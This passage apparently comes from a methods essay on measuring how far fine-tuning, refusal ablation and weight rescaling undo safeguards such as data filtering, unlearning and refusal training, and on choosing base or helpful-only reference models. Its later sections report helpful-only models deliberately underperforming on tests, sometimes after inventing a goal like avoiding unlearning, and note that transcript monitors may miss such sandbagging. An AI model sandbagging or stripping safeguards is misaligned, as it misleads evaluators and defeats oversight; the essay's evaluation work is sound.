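- The unfiltered counterpart, which nobody had attacked, answered 42.97% correctly.

In this run, the filter's measured effect had disappeared about three fifths of the way through the attack. This qualifies the claim that the filtered models withstand 10,000 steps. EleutherAI describes the result as eventual recovery that takes much more compute than it does for unlearned models. The attack did little damage elsewhere, lowering the model's MMLU score from 44.3% to 42.7%.

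The recovery ratio is 105%, but the lead over the counterpart is four questions out of 868. The gap between S and B is so small that the 95% interval is about ±57 percentage points, if the errors in the three scores are independent. Choosing the best checkpoint also makes T slightly too high. The data are compatible with full recovery and with recovery of only half the gap.

The 105% has a more basic problem. It compares a model that has gone through the attack with an unfiltered model that has not. Some of the papers in the attack were also used to write the WMDP questions, so the same attack would probably have improved the unfiltered model's score as well.

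In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) applied the same attack to the strongly filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart. They fine-tuned each model on 1,172 of the biology questions and tested it on 100 others, repeating this three times with the training questions in a different order each time. The unfiltered model averaged 60.0% on the test questions and the filtered model 45.3%.

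They then repeated the attack on the filtered model after rescaling some of its weights. The rescaling doesn't change any of the model's answers, but it changes how each fine-tuning step alters the model. With the rescaling, the filtered model reached 54.0%.

The next table shows how much the choice of reference matters. It uses 39.9% for S and 52.8% for the unattacked counterpart's score, both from O'Brien and colleagues. The table's percentages are rough because those two scores cover all 1,273 questions, while the post-attack scores cover only 100.

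| Attack on the filtered model | T | Recovery, counterpart not attacked (B = 52.8%) | Recovery, counterpart attacked (B = 60.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without rescaling | 45.3% | 42% | 27% |
| With rescaling | 54.0% | 109% | 70% |

Both choices of B can be useful. Comparing with the unattacked counterpart shows whether an attacker ends up with a model as capable as the one the developer would have released without filtering. In the lower row, the attacked model is roughly that capable. Comparing with the attacked counterpart shows whether the filter still holds the attacker back, given that the same attacker could have improved an unfiltered model too. In this comparison, the filtered model still seems to lag by six points, though with 100 test questions that difference could easily be noise.

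Once the counterpart without the safeguard exists, attacking it takes little compute, so there is little excuse for omitting this attack. An attack by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two GPUs, whereas training the model took 15,600 GPU-hours.

### The same effort, with different settings

Rescaling shows why a matched attack requires equal tuning effort and not just identical settings. Rosati and colleagues also found a rescaling that slowed the unfiltered model. After the attack, this model scored only 42.7%, slightly below the filtered model's 45.3%, although rescaling had changed neither its knowledge nor its initial answers. An evaluator using one fixed set of attack settings could therefore find that filtering helps or hurts, depending on how the developer scaled the weights.

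They demonstrate the reason in a small experiment on a frozen language model with a trainable layer on top. They prepared 14 versions that gave identical outputs but differed in one internal scale. At a fixed learning rate, some versions learned the task within a few steps, and others failed to learn it in 500. For any scale above zero, adjusting the learning rate to the scale would exactly cancel the difference. The apparent resistance came from a learning rate that did not suit the model.

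Rosati and colleagues infer from the *Deep Ignorance* results that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance once scaling is taken into account, but their experiment does not establish this. They tried a rescaling that sped up the filtered model and one that slowed down the unfiltered model, but none that sped up the unfiltered model. Their theory implies that the fastest available versions of the two models should be compared. Their attack was also short, at 293 steps, and the filtered model's best average on new questions stayed below the unfiltered model's.

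The evaluator should search for good settings separately for the safeguarded model and the reference, using the same range of options and number of trials, and compare the best results. Deeb and Roger did this with six learning rates. When they tested RepNoise, a safeguard designed to resist fine-tuning, they widened the search and then got the safeguarded model to the same accuracy as the fine-tuned original.

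### A filtered model as a control for new knowledge

An attack on an unlearned model can raise its score by restoring access to knowledge still in the weights or by teaching the model something new. The tampered score alone doesn't distinguish between the two. Applying the same attack to a filtered model gives an estimate of how much the attack teaches, because a filtered model never learned most of the relevant material and so has little to restore.

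Write S_f and T_f for the filtered model's scores before and after the attack. Then

restored knowledge ≈ (T − S) − (T_f − S_f)

For example, if an unlearned model rises from 30% to 50% under attack and a filtered model rises from 30% to 36%, about six points of the unlearned model's 20-point gain are newly learned and about 14 are recovered. For this comparison to work, the two models should have the same architecture and, apart from the safeguard, the same training. The *Deep Ignorance* collection makes this possible because it includes versions of the unfiltered model with safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues added after pretraining.

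Circuit breaking is one of these safeguards. Like RMU, it disrupts the model's activations on hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned filtered models and circuit-broken models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with no special focus on biology. The filtered models' scores on the biology questions stayed the same, so the fine-tuning taught them nothing useful for the test. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their biology scores, so they must already have contained the knowledge. Fine-tuning on unrelated text is also easy to add to other evaluations because it does not require a hazardous dataset.

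When the attack does contain relevant material, the estimate is less clear. In the experiment by Rosati and colleagues, the filtered model gained roughly five points without rescaling and 14 with it, if its score of 39.9% on the full test is a fair starting point. An evaluator who used the attack without rescaling as the control would attribute less of an unlearned model's gain to new learning than one who used the attack with rescaling. The control needs the same tuning effort as the attack whose gain it is used to explain.

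The filtered model may also learn more slowly than the unlearned model because filtering removes some of the surrounding concepts that make new facts easier to learn. In that case the filtered model's gain would be too low, and the formula would count some newly taught knowledge as restored. But no filter catches everything, so the filtered model probably knows a little of the hazardous material, which pushes the error in the opposite direction. The formula gives a reasonable estimate, but not one precise enough to report to the nearest point.

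### Why fast relearning is weak evidence

Che and colleagues could undo unlearning in 16 steps. Researchers often treat such fast relearning as a sign that knowledge still in the model's weights gave it a head start.

Rosati and colleagues show with a simple example that the inference can fail. The input x is either −1 or +1, and the correct answer is x itself. The model's output is a·x, where a is its only adjustable number. The developer releases it with a = 0, so the output is always zero and reveals nothing about the correct answer. The training loss is ½(a − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at a = 0, so one training step of size 1 moves a to exactly 1, and the model then answers every input correctly. One step was enough because the model already had the right input and needed to learn only one number, not because it had hidden knowledge of the answers.

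A head start can also come from general training. In another experiment, Rosati and colleagues trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to sort news articles by topic. They then used unlearning to suppress its ability to tell world news from business news, and counted the training steps needed to restore it:

| Model | Steps to reach the target |
|---|---|
| Trained on the task, then unlearned | 252 on average |
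| Random weights, no pretraining | More than 1,000 |
| Pretrained, but never trained on the task | 75 on average |

Learning speed alone cannot show that the unlearned model retained anything specific to the task, because general pretraining was enough for fast learning. The pretrained model, which had never been trained on the task, learned more than three times as fast as the unlearned model. A comparison with only the random model would make the unlearned model appear to have kept a good deal of what it had learned.

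The pretrained model is an imperfect control because it differed from the unlearned model in more than its experience with the suppressed topics. The unlearned model still recognised the other two news topics with 96% accuracy, compared with 34% for the pretrained model. The result also doesn't prove that unlearning removed everything. In one run, rescaling cut the number of steps the unlearned model needed from 280 to 25 without changing its initial answers. The number of steps depends so much on the set-up that it is a poor measure of what a model knows.

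Even the order of the training data can matter. Rosati and colleagues trained Pythia-160M on a fixed block of task data, placing the block at different points in a longer run. The later the block came, the faster the model tended to relearn the task afterwards. An unfiltered counterpart should therefore be trained on its data in the same order as the filtered model wherever possible, at least if the evaluator plans to compare relearning speed.

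These results weaken the argument for hidden knowledge based on the 16 steps reported by Che and colleagues. They matter much less for Deeb and Roger's experiment, which does not depend on speed. In the example with x and a, training on one case helps with every other because the same rule applies to all of them. News topics likewise have regularities that carry over from one article to the next. Random birthdays follow no such rule, and the years of unrelated events follow hardly any. If a model trained only on other events gives the right year for a new one, general learning ability is not a plausible explanation.

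This is less settled for WMDP, because its questions share more background and Deeb and Roger had no model that had never seen the material. The filtered *Deep Ignorance* models come close to being such models. An evaluator could retrain one of them on part of the reduced WMDP set, test it on the rest, and measure how much its score rises. An unlearned version of the unfiltered model would have to improve by clearly more than that for its gain to count as evidence of hidden knowledge.

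## Using the pretrained base model

Outsiders can rarely get a pre-safeguard checkpoint, so the base model is often the most similar model to the released one that they can download. It was trained on the same pretraining text but has had no refusal training. If the developer added refusals or unlearning afterwards, the base model should still have any knowledge those safeguards suppressed.

However, a chat model differs from its base model in more than its safeguards. The developer has also trained it to follow instructions and, in many recent models, to reason at length and use tools. The gap between S and B therefore reflects both the safeguards and this other training, so B can be too low or too high as a reference.

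### Scores on WMDP

The problem is small on multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues scored the base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-2 7B (2024) and Gemma-3 4B (2025) on the WMDP biology questions.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 868 robust questions | 1,076 cloze questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B, base | 67.32% | 58.29% | 42.94% |
| OLMo-2 7B, instruction-tuned | 66.38% | 56.45% | 45.35% |
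| Gemma-3 4B, base | 61.04% | 52.42% | 36.15% |
| Gemma-3 4B, instruction-tuned | 63.86% | 53.69% | 38.10% |

None of the differences between base and instruction-tuned versions exceeds two standard errors, assuming the errors in the scores are independent. The largest difference is Gemma's 2.8-point gain on the full set, or 36 more correct answers. Of these, 25 were on the 405 questions that other models could guess from the options alone, so instruction tuning seems to have improved Gemma's test-taking more than its knowledge of biology.

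Suppose unlearning lowers each instruction-tuned model to 30% on the full set, and tampering then restores its original score exactly. With the base model as the reference, the recovery ratio is 97% for OLMo-2 and 109% for Gemma-3. Both figures are close enough to the true 100% for most purposes.

The base model is not a useful reference on WMDP when refusal training is the only safeguard, because refusal training hardly affects the score. Gemma's S would then be about 63.9% and its B 61.0%, so the denominator of the recovery ratio would be negative.

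### Where the base model scores too low

Open-ended questions are much harder for a base model, because it has learned to continue text rather than answer requests. Given a bare question, it may write more questions, or a forum thread that never answers it. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Base LLMs refuse too* that the Gemma 2 9B base model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense when given the chat version's prompt format, so they had to alter the format slightly before testing the model.

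A low B of this kind can greatly inflate the recovery ratio. Suppose a chat model gives good answers to 2% of a set of open-ended requests before tampering and 48% afterwards, while its base model scores only 20% because it often fails to answer. The recovery ratio is 46/18, or 256%. If better prompting raises the base model's score to 44%, the ratio falls to 110%, although the tampered model has not changed.

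Prompting can't make up for skills that the base model never learned. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Thinking*, for example, is a version of an open-weight model further trained for long reasoning and tool calling. A tampered copy of such a model would probably far outscore the base model on a cybersecurity test that requires running programs, reading the output and revising a plan. The excess over 100% would mostly measure skills from later training, which the safeguard may never have suppressed.

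### Getting answers from a base model

The simplest remedy is to score the answer options by their likelihood, using either the letters A to D, as Dombrowski and colleagues do, or the full answers, as in the cloze format. Letter scoring still requires the model to connect each answer with its letter. The cloze format doesn't, and it looks more like ordinary text. In the table above, both instruction-tuned versions score about two points higher than base on the cloze questions, although these features might be expected to favour base models.

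Likelihood scoring measures whether a model recognises the right answer, not whether it can explain or use it. It also gives the model no room to reason before answering. The base model's disadvantage shrinks partly because the test leaves out skills the chat model gained later. The evaluator has to use the same scoring for S, T and B, since OLMo-2's base model scores 67% in one format and 43% in the other.

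If the test needs written answers, the evaluator can prompt the base model with several answered questions followed by a new one, and the model continues the pattern. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, describe a careful version of this for Gemma-3 27B. To ask for the area of a lake, they write five sentences that give the areas of other places, then an unfinished sentence about the lake. They choose examples from across the range of sizes so that the prompt doesn't push the model towards large or small numbers. They cut off each reply at the first line break, repeat the request 64 times, and take the most common answer, counting numbers within 5% of each other as the same.

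Adding worked examples to the prompt doesn't change the weights, but it doesn't help every model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports that eight examples raised one base model's score from 57% to 74% and lowered another's from 98% to 93%. These scores count a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts is correct, so a model can already give many badly formatted replies and still get credit. An evaluator should try several prompts on questions outside the test and keep the best one.

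If the base model gets examples in its prompt, the safeguarded and tampered models should get them too. Otherwise, B will include a benefit that S and T lack. Examples can also draw out knowledge that a safeguard has suppressed, so O'Brien and colleagues use a prompt with 16 question-and-answer pairs as an attack on safeguarded models.

The most thorough remedy is to give the base model some instruction training on benign data. It can then answer open-ended requests in roughly the same way as the chat model, so the evaluator can use one prompt for both. But this training changes the reference model. For example, the multiple-choice training that O'Brien and colleagues gave two of their models also lowered general knowledge scores by two to three points and raised LAMBADA scores by eight to ten.

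It can also be hard to tell whether fine-tuning has brought out what a model already knew or taught it something new. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a formal framework for this distinction. The evaluator can reduce the risk of teaching the model something new by removing biology, chemistry and cybersecurity material from the training data and keeping the training short.

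### Where the base model scores too high

With good prompting, a base model can also recall more facts than its chat version. Khalil and Mourad entered a competition in which models had to recall facts, such as a stadium's capacity or the city where someone died, without looking anything up. Gemma-3 27B's base model scored 0.684 when prompted with worked examples, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.568 through its chat interface. The base model did better on all six types of fact.

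Prompt format doesn't seem to explain the difference. In a smaller test on the areas of 100 places, the base model got 88% right and the instruction-tuned version 59%. When Khalil and Mourad gave the instruction-tuned version the same text-completion prompts, it still got 58%. These figures are slightly too high because they used the same 100 questions to choose each model's best wording, but that is unlikely to explain a 30-point gap.

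They infer that the instruction-tuned model forgot facts. Their main evidence is that the base model gave the correct area at least once in its repeated answers for 95% of places, while the instruction-tuned model did so for 69%. But each model gave only 8 to 12 answers per prompt, and a fact that never appears in a dozen answers may still be in the weights. Retraining on unrelated facts, as Deeb and Roger did, would be a better test.

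The loss varies a lot between models. On the same 100 places, it was 35 points for Gemma-3 12B but 8 for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral-Nemo.

Other tests give the opposite result, even for the same model. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares base and instruction-tuned versions on 94 tasks about real-world statistical distributions. The instruction-tuned version did at least as well overall in every model family, including Gemma-3 27B, though it did worse on some individual tasks. Whether a base model is too high a standard therefore depends on the test and the prompt, and an evaluator can't settle it from one published comparison.

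A reference score that is too high makes tampering look less successful than it was. If unlearning had cut the instruction-tuned model's score in the competition from 0.568 to 0.300, and tampering had then restored all of it, the recovery ratio against the base model would be only 70%. The missing 30% would be due to instruction tuning, not the safeguard. The shortfall would offer little reassurance if the developer had also published the base model, because an attacker could use that instead.

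### Safeguards in the base model

If a developer filters its pretraining data as a safeguard, using the base model as the reference hides the filter's effect, because the base model was trained on the filtered data. For instance, the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model is itself a base model. If someone added unlearning to it and an attacker undid only the unlearning, the recovery ratio would be 100%, even though the model would still score about 13 points below its unfiltered counterpart.

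Base models can also refuse requests. Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. The base models refused 48% of them on average, compared with 90% for the chat versions, and both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests. The models are old and they counted refusals by looking for common refusal phrases, so the exact rates matter less than the finding that refusals were common before any chat training.

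Base models may refuse requests because pretraining data now contain text written by chatbots, including refusals. That can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA 1 refused about half of the requests and most of its training data predate ChatGPT. Its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. Commenters on the post suggested that filtering may contribute, since Google removed unsafe text from Gemma 2's pretraining data.

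The prompt also has a large effect on how often a base model refuses. In a follow-up check in the same discussion, the older base model Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain format labeled "User" and "Assistant". When the prompt also included an introduction describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, often by claiming that it didn't understand or couldn't help. An evaluator who adds such an introduction to get better answers from a base model may therefore get more refusals.

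Training a base model on harmless instruction data does not guarantee a reference model that complies with harmful requests, even if the data contains no refusals. In 2026, researchers studying helpful-only models trained open base models on transcripts of harmless mathematics. The models learned to follow instructions on other subjects too, but some of them often refused harmful requests.

A base model may already have most of what it needs to refuse selectively. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained simple classifiers to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using a model's activations. With three base models, the classifiers ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 91% to 94% of the time, compared with 95% to 98% for the chat versions. A classifier that used only the words in the prompt did so 83% to 85% of the time, so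 much of the classifiers' performance probably comes from vocabulary. Still, instruction training may only have to teach a base model to act as an assistant, and refusals may then follow from pretraining text about how assistants behave.

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) note in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* that benign fine-tuning can also weaken existing refusals. The same harmless data could therefore add refusals to the reference model and remove them from the chat model.

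These refusals lower B on open-ended tests. Suppose a base model trained on benign instructions complies with 60% of hazardous requests, a tampered chat model complies with 95%, and each gives a good answer to 70% of the requests it complies with. Then B = 42% and T = 66.5%, and if S = 2%, the recovery ratio is 161%, even though the two models answer equally well when they comply. The evaluator should therefore measure the reference model's compliance rate after any instruction training. If the model still refuses often, likelihood scoring can provide a B for knowledge, but the model isn't a suitable reference for open-ended requests.

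### Which developers publish a base model

Several recent developers release the pretrained base model. The European Open Source AI Index lists separate base checkpoints for Xiaomi's MiMo and Tencent's Hunyuan models. Microsoft did not release one for Phi-4, and *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* attributes this to safety concerns.

A published "base" model may also have had some instruction training. In the second phase of O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining, about a fifth of the text came from Flan and StackExchange, which they class as instruction data. They included this data partly to familiarize the models with the format of the tests. It makes a base model easier to question, but the model's scores no longer show what training on ordinary text alone would have produced.

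Arcee AI released two base checkpoints of *Trinity Large*. Base was taken after the full 17 trillion tokens of pretraining. TrueBase was taken after 10 trillion, before the final phase of pretraining, in which the developer gradually lowers the learning rate. Arcee AI says that TrueBase has seen no instruction data, so it is the better choice for checking whether refusals were present before any instruction data was deliberately added. Base is probably the better reference for knowledge, because TrueBase has seen 7 trillion fewer tokens and could score lower for that reason alone.

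## Using a helpful-only version

A helpful-only version is meant to show what the finished model can do when it doesn't refuse. Unlike a base model, it has usually learned to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools, so it can handle open-ended requests. If it differs from the released model only in never refusing, its score is the right B for measuring how far an attack has undone refusal training.

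A helpful-only version is less suitable for other safeguards, such as data filtering and unlearning, because it still lacks whatever they removed. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes such a case at OpenAI. The company filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. The helpful-only gpt-oss was trained on the same reduced data, so, like a base model, it can't show the effect of the filter.

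A helpful-only version is unnecessary if the released model already answers the test questions. In Wallace and colleagues' cybersecurity tests, gpt-oss never refused. They also used the ordinary version of OpenAI's closed model o3 for these tests because it refused only 0.7% of the time.

### How developers and outsiders make one

A developer can make a helpful-only model by leaving refusals out of its training from the start. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made this way. Its developers removed safety-related requests and refusals from the data used after pretraining, then trained the model with a reward for answering every query. This version therefore has no refusal training to undo. However, it was trained differently from the released model, so the two may differ in more than their willingness to answer.

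Developers and outsiders can also retrain a finished model to comply by fine-tuning it on examples of compliance or rewarding it for complying. This is much cheaper than repeating all the training that follows pretraining.

Refusal ablation involves no training. When a model is about to refuse, its activations tend to shift in a characteristic direction, and ablation edits the weights so that they can no longer produce that shift. The resulting models are often called "abliterated". The method does not work on every model. Dombrowski and colleagues could not find a suitable direction in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model they tested, or make a high-quality ablated version of Llama-3.1-405B, the largest.

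### When the comparison is circular

Outsiders can rarely get a developer's own helpful-only version, so they have to make one or download someone else's. Retraining and ablation are both forms of tampering, so an outsider's helpful-only model is itself tampered. If the evaluator uses it as the reference for a second tampered model, the recovery ratio only compares one attack with another.

Two attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct show how much measured recovery depends on the reference model. The released model complied with almost none of Dombrowski and colleagues' biology requests, but it complied with 73% after fine-tuning on harmful examples and 98% after ablation. Fine-tuning therefore recovered 74% of the model's willingness to comply if the ablated model is the reference, while ablation recovered 134% if the fine-tuned model is the reference. If the evaluator uses the same attack to make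 both the tested model and the reference, measured recovery will be close to 100% however badly the attack works.

A developer's version can have the same problem, because OpenAI made its helpful-only gpt-oss by retraining a model that already refused harmful requests. The comparison can still be useful if the evaluator describes it accurately. Wallace and colleagues wanted to know what a skilled attacker could do with millions of dollars' worth of computing time, so comparing scores with their version could show how close a cheap attack comes to an expensive one.

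The circularity disappears if the helpful-only version never had the safeguard under test. For example, the helpful-only Llama-3-8B-Instruct that Che and colleagues tested had lost its refusals but had never gone through unlearning. It can therefore serve as a reference for their unlearned versions of the same model, much as a pre-safeguard checkpoint would, with the advantage that it also answers open-ended requests.

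### The helpful-only gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues started from a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They trained it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that complied with unsafe prompts so that the model would produce more of them. After a little tuning of the training settings, the model's refusal rate on such prompts was near 0%, and it kept its performance on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

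The difference was clearest on a set of long-form questions about making biological weapons, with answers marked by an automated grader against detailed criteria. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question, so its score did not measure its knowledge. Only a version that answers the questions can provide B for a test like this.

Wallace and colleagues also trained gpt-oss to do as well as possible at biology, using specialist datasets and practice with a web browser. That model would not be a suitable helpful-only reference because its training added skills that the released model lacked, so B would be too high and recovery would look too low. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of its improvement to the end of refusals and to the browsing tool, but some of it came from greater ability in biology. An evaluator who wants to measure willingness should use the version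 with only anti-refusal training.

The GPQA result is good evidence that the reinforcement learning did not damage the model's scientific reasoning. It is weaker evidence about written answers, because GPQA is multiple-choice and a model can keep its score while its written answers get noticeably worse.

### Lost answer quality

Dombrowski and colleagues found this kind of damage when they removed refusals from Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, both 2024 model families. They gave each model 100 harmless trivia questions before and after, and had Claude 3.5 Haiku grade the written answers. The table shows the scores for some of the models. Fine-tuning here means training on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant replies.

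| Model | Released model | After refusal ablation | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80% | 81% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% | 92% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97% | 98% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97% | not available | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 87% | 82% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 93% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97% | 97% | 89% |

Dombrowski and colleagues put the typical loss from fine-tuning at 10 to 30 percentage points for the Llama models. The individual losses across both families range from 5 to 23 points, and in the Llama family they are smallest for the 405B model. The largest loss from ablation was 5 points, in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and with 100 questions a difference of that size could easily be noise.

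An evaluator using only WMDP would have missed the damage, because Llama-3.1-8B scored 73% on its biology questions both before and after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on sets of harmless replies also lowered answer quality, by 6 to 19 points, so the harmful content of the training examples can't be the whole explanation. The style of the replies may play a part. In the published samples from the harmful set, the replies agree to help but soon ask the user for more details, and a model that copies this habit would do badly on trivia. The damage seems to come from brief fine-tuning on a small, narrow dataset, so it isn't evidence that all retraining lowers answer quality. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that a better-resourced developer can avoid at least some of the damage.

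These results suggest that ablation is the better choice for an outsider, but it can leave some refusals in place. Llama models with at least 8 billion parameters complied almost completely after ablation, while smaller ones complied noticeably less. A researcher who spent a week comparing the two methods also reported that ablation preserved the model's other behaviour but left some refusals, and that full compliance usually required fine-tuning.

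### Refusals and sandbagging

The researchers who trained base models on harmless mathematics in 2026 mainly wanted to know how well existing helpful-only models work. They tested helpful-only versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They also tested two open models, Jinx 32B (a helpful-only version of Qwen3-32B) and an ablated version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

Most of these models complied with almost every harmful request. Sonnet 4.5 sometimes refused on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful prompts, and on several other tests, and Opus 4.5 did so to a lesser extent. Sonnet 4.5 and Jinx also often expressed regret when a user asked about a harmful answer they had just given. A model like this might start to help and then stop during a test with several rounds of conversation.

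The ablated Qwen model had a less obvious fault, which appeared when it was asked about subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. Qwen models are trained not to discuss these subjects. The standard Qwen3.5 refused 21% of the time and gave answers that followed the government's line 72.5% of the time. The ablated version never refused, but 96.5% of its answers followed the government's line, so ablation had not made the model answer frankly. If a developer had trained a model to be vague or misleading about pathogens, an ablated version could likewise comply with every request and still be a poor reference.

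To test for sandbagging, the researchers gave the models simple arithmetic problems together with documents suggesting that a high score would have unwelcome consequences. When the instructions also gave the model a goal that a high score would obstruct, the helpful-only Opus 4.5 underperformed on purpose much more often than the standard version. The standard model often recognised the situation as a test and rejected the premise, whereas the helpful-only version reasoned that the assigned goal mattered more than accuracy. The other helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their standard counterparts, or less.

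This problem is fairly narrow because a test of hazardous knowledge doesn't normally give the model a reason to fail. The risk is greater in agentic tests, in which the model carries out a task over many steps, because the instructions often include a goal and the files may contain information about the evaluation.

### Training a better helpful-only model

The same researchers trained their own helpful-only versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. They began with a simple method that combined fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on compliance with harmful requests, and added mathematics problems to preserve general ability. The resulting models shared many faults with the existing ones. They often expressed regret for their harmful answers, agreed with users' delusions, and showed some emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour made them behave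 badly in unrelated situations. Fine-tuning on the same amount of harmless data did not cause serious misalignment, so the compliance examples were probably responsible.

They got better results by teaching the model a consistent character. They wrote a description of how a helpful-only model should think and behave, and trained the model on conversations about it as well as on harmful requests. A second variant added synthetic documents based on the description. Both methods reduced regret and emergent misalignment while keeping compliance with StrongREJECT prompts high, but agreement with delusions remained a problem.

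Models trained on the synthetic documents also sandbagged significantly more than either the standard models or the other helpful-only ones, which is a serious drawback for capability testing. They occasionally sandbagged even when they had been given no goal, after inventing one such as avoiding unlearning. The version trained only on conversations and harmful requests therefore seems the better choice for supplying B. Its character was less consistent, but regret and odd opinions matter less for a reference score than deliberate failure does.

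The same reasoning applies to the helpful-only GPT-4o. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* gives it a misalignment score of 7% because it behaves badly in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. This behaviour would be unacceptable in a public product, but it is not a reason to distrust the model's score on a biology test.

### How the faults change the recovery ratio

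Residual refusal, lost answer quality and sandbagging all lower B, which makes the recovery ratio too high. Suppose a fully willing and undamaged version of a model would answer 60% of a set of hazardous requests well. The released model refuses them all, so S = 0, and an attack raises the score to T = 45%. The correct recovery ratio is 75%.

| Fault in the reference model | B | Recovery ratio |
|---|---|---|
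| None | 60% | 75% |
| It deliberately fails 5% of the requests it could answer well | 57% | 79% |
| It refuses 10% of requests | 54% | 83% |
| It gives a quarter fewer good answers | 45% | 100% |
| All three | 38.5% | 117% |

Fine-tuning lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on trivia questions by about a quarter, from 93% to 70%. If it lowers scores on hazardous questions as much, the reference model's loss alone would make an attack that recovered three quarters of the original model's ability appear to have recovered all of it.

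In this example, if the reference scores only a fraction f of what it should, the ratio increases by a factor of 1/f. It increases by more if S is above zero, because the same drop in B removes a larger fraction of the gap between B and S.

The tampered model may have the same faults, particularly if someone made it the same way as the reference. If both models give a quarter fewer good answers, T falls to about 34% and B to 45%, and the ratio is 75% again. The errors cancel in the ratio, but both scores understate what a more careful attacker could get from the model.

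### Helpful-only versions in 2026 system cards

Developers of closed models use helpful-only versions for a similar purpose and describe them in system cards, the reports they publish when they release a model. In July 2026, Anthropic tested a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 on running influence campaigns, which the standard model refused to do. The helpful-only version was far from able to run a campaign on its own. Anthropic could not have told from the standard model's refusals whether it also lacked the ability.

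Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September. It defines the helpful-only version as one without any safeguards. That version still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks that were harmful or could be put to harmful use. Anthropic had noticed the same tendency in the helpful-only version of Mythos 5, and believes that it does not significantly affect its conclusions about biological and chemical risk. That may well be right for a broad judgement based on many kinds of evidence, but a recovery ratio is more sensitive because any points missing from B are also missing from the denominator.

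The experts who tested Mythos 5.1 by hand generally used a helpful-only version from an earlier stage of training. They noted overoptimistic plans, quantities the model had guessed, and calculations that were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Anthropic saw some of these faults in other versions too, but says they may be more pronounced in the helpful-only one.

An earlier version can also score lower because it has had less training. Anthropic calls its version representative, and Wallace and colleagues say their near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss had similar capabilities to the released model. An evaluator can test these claims by comparing the two versions on harmless tasks.

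### Checks to run first

The evaluator should first measure how often the helpful-only model complies with requests that have the same subject and format as the main test. A low refusal rate on questions about ordinary crime is weak evidence of a low refusal rate on biology questions. The number of requests also matters. If a model refuses none of the 283 biology requests in Dombrowski and colleagues' set, its true refusal rate on requests of that kind is probably below about 1% (the 95% upper limit for zero events in n trials is roughly 3/n). With only 30 requests, the limit would be about 10%. Someone should also read a sample of the replies, because automated graders can misjudge incoherent text, and a reply can comply without containing anything useful.

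If some refusals remain, asking again may be enough. A model that refuses at random one time in ten will refuse the same request three times in a row only once in a thousand. Wallace and colleagues handled other models' refusals partly by sampling repeatedly until they got an answer. The evaluator should keep the first answer that complies, not the best of several, and treat the tampered model the same way. The report should separately count any requests that the reference always refuses. Dropping them would probably remove some of the most hazardous requests and make the test easier.

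The next check is to compare the helpful-only version with the standard model on harmless tasks. The standard model has no reason to refuse these, so if it clearly outperforms the helpful-only version, the helpful-only version has probably been damaged or trained less. Some of the tasks should require written answers, preferably in a neighbouring subject such as ordinary laboratory work. If both models score around 90%, a comparison on 100 questions has a margin of error of about ±8 points. Narrowing it to ±5 takes about 280 questions, or fewer if the evaluator compares the two models question by question.

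Sandbagging is harder to rule out. Repeated sampling helps if the model fails on purpose only some of the time. A model that deliberately fails a question on half of its attempts has only a 3% chance of failing five times in a row. But ordinary uncertainty also makes answers vary, and a model that guesses on a four-choice question has a 76% chance of being right at least once in five attempts. The check therefore works better with written answers, and the standard model's results on harmless questions show how much variation to expect. Repeated sampling will not catch a model that fails every time, but a pattern of failing easy questions while answering harder ones correctly may reveal the sandbagging.

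Anthropic looks for sandbagging by having a model grade transcripts. For Mythos 5.1, it sampled 500 from the helpful-only version's automated biology tests, and none scored more than 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. One scored higher for strange behaviour because it broke down into gibberish. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic examined 1,000 transcripts from several versions, including a helpful-only one. This method depends on the tested model leaving signs of its intentions in the text. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, summarises Anthropic's view as that a model that sandbagged would probably mention it at some point, and doubts that this will remain true.

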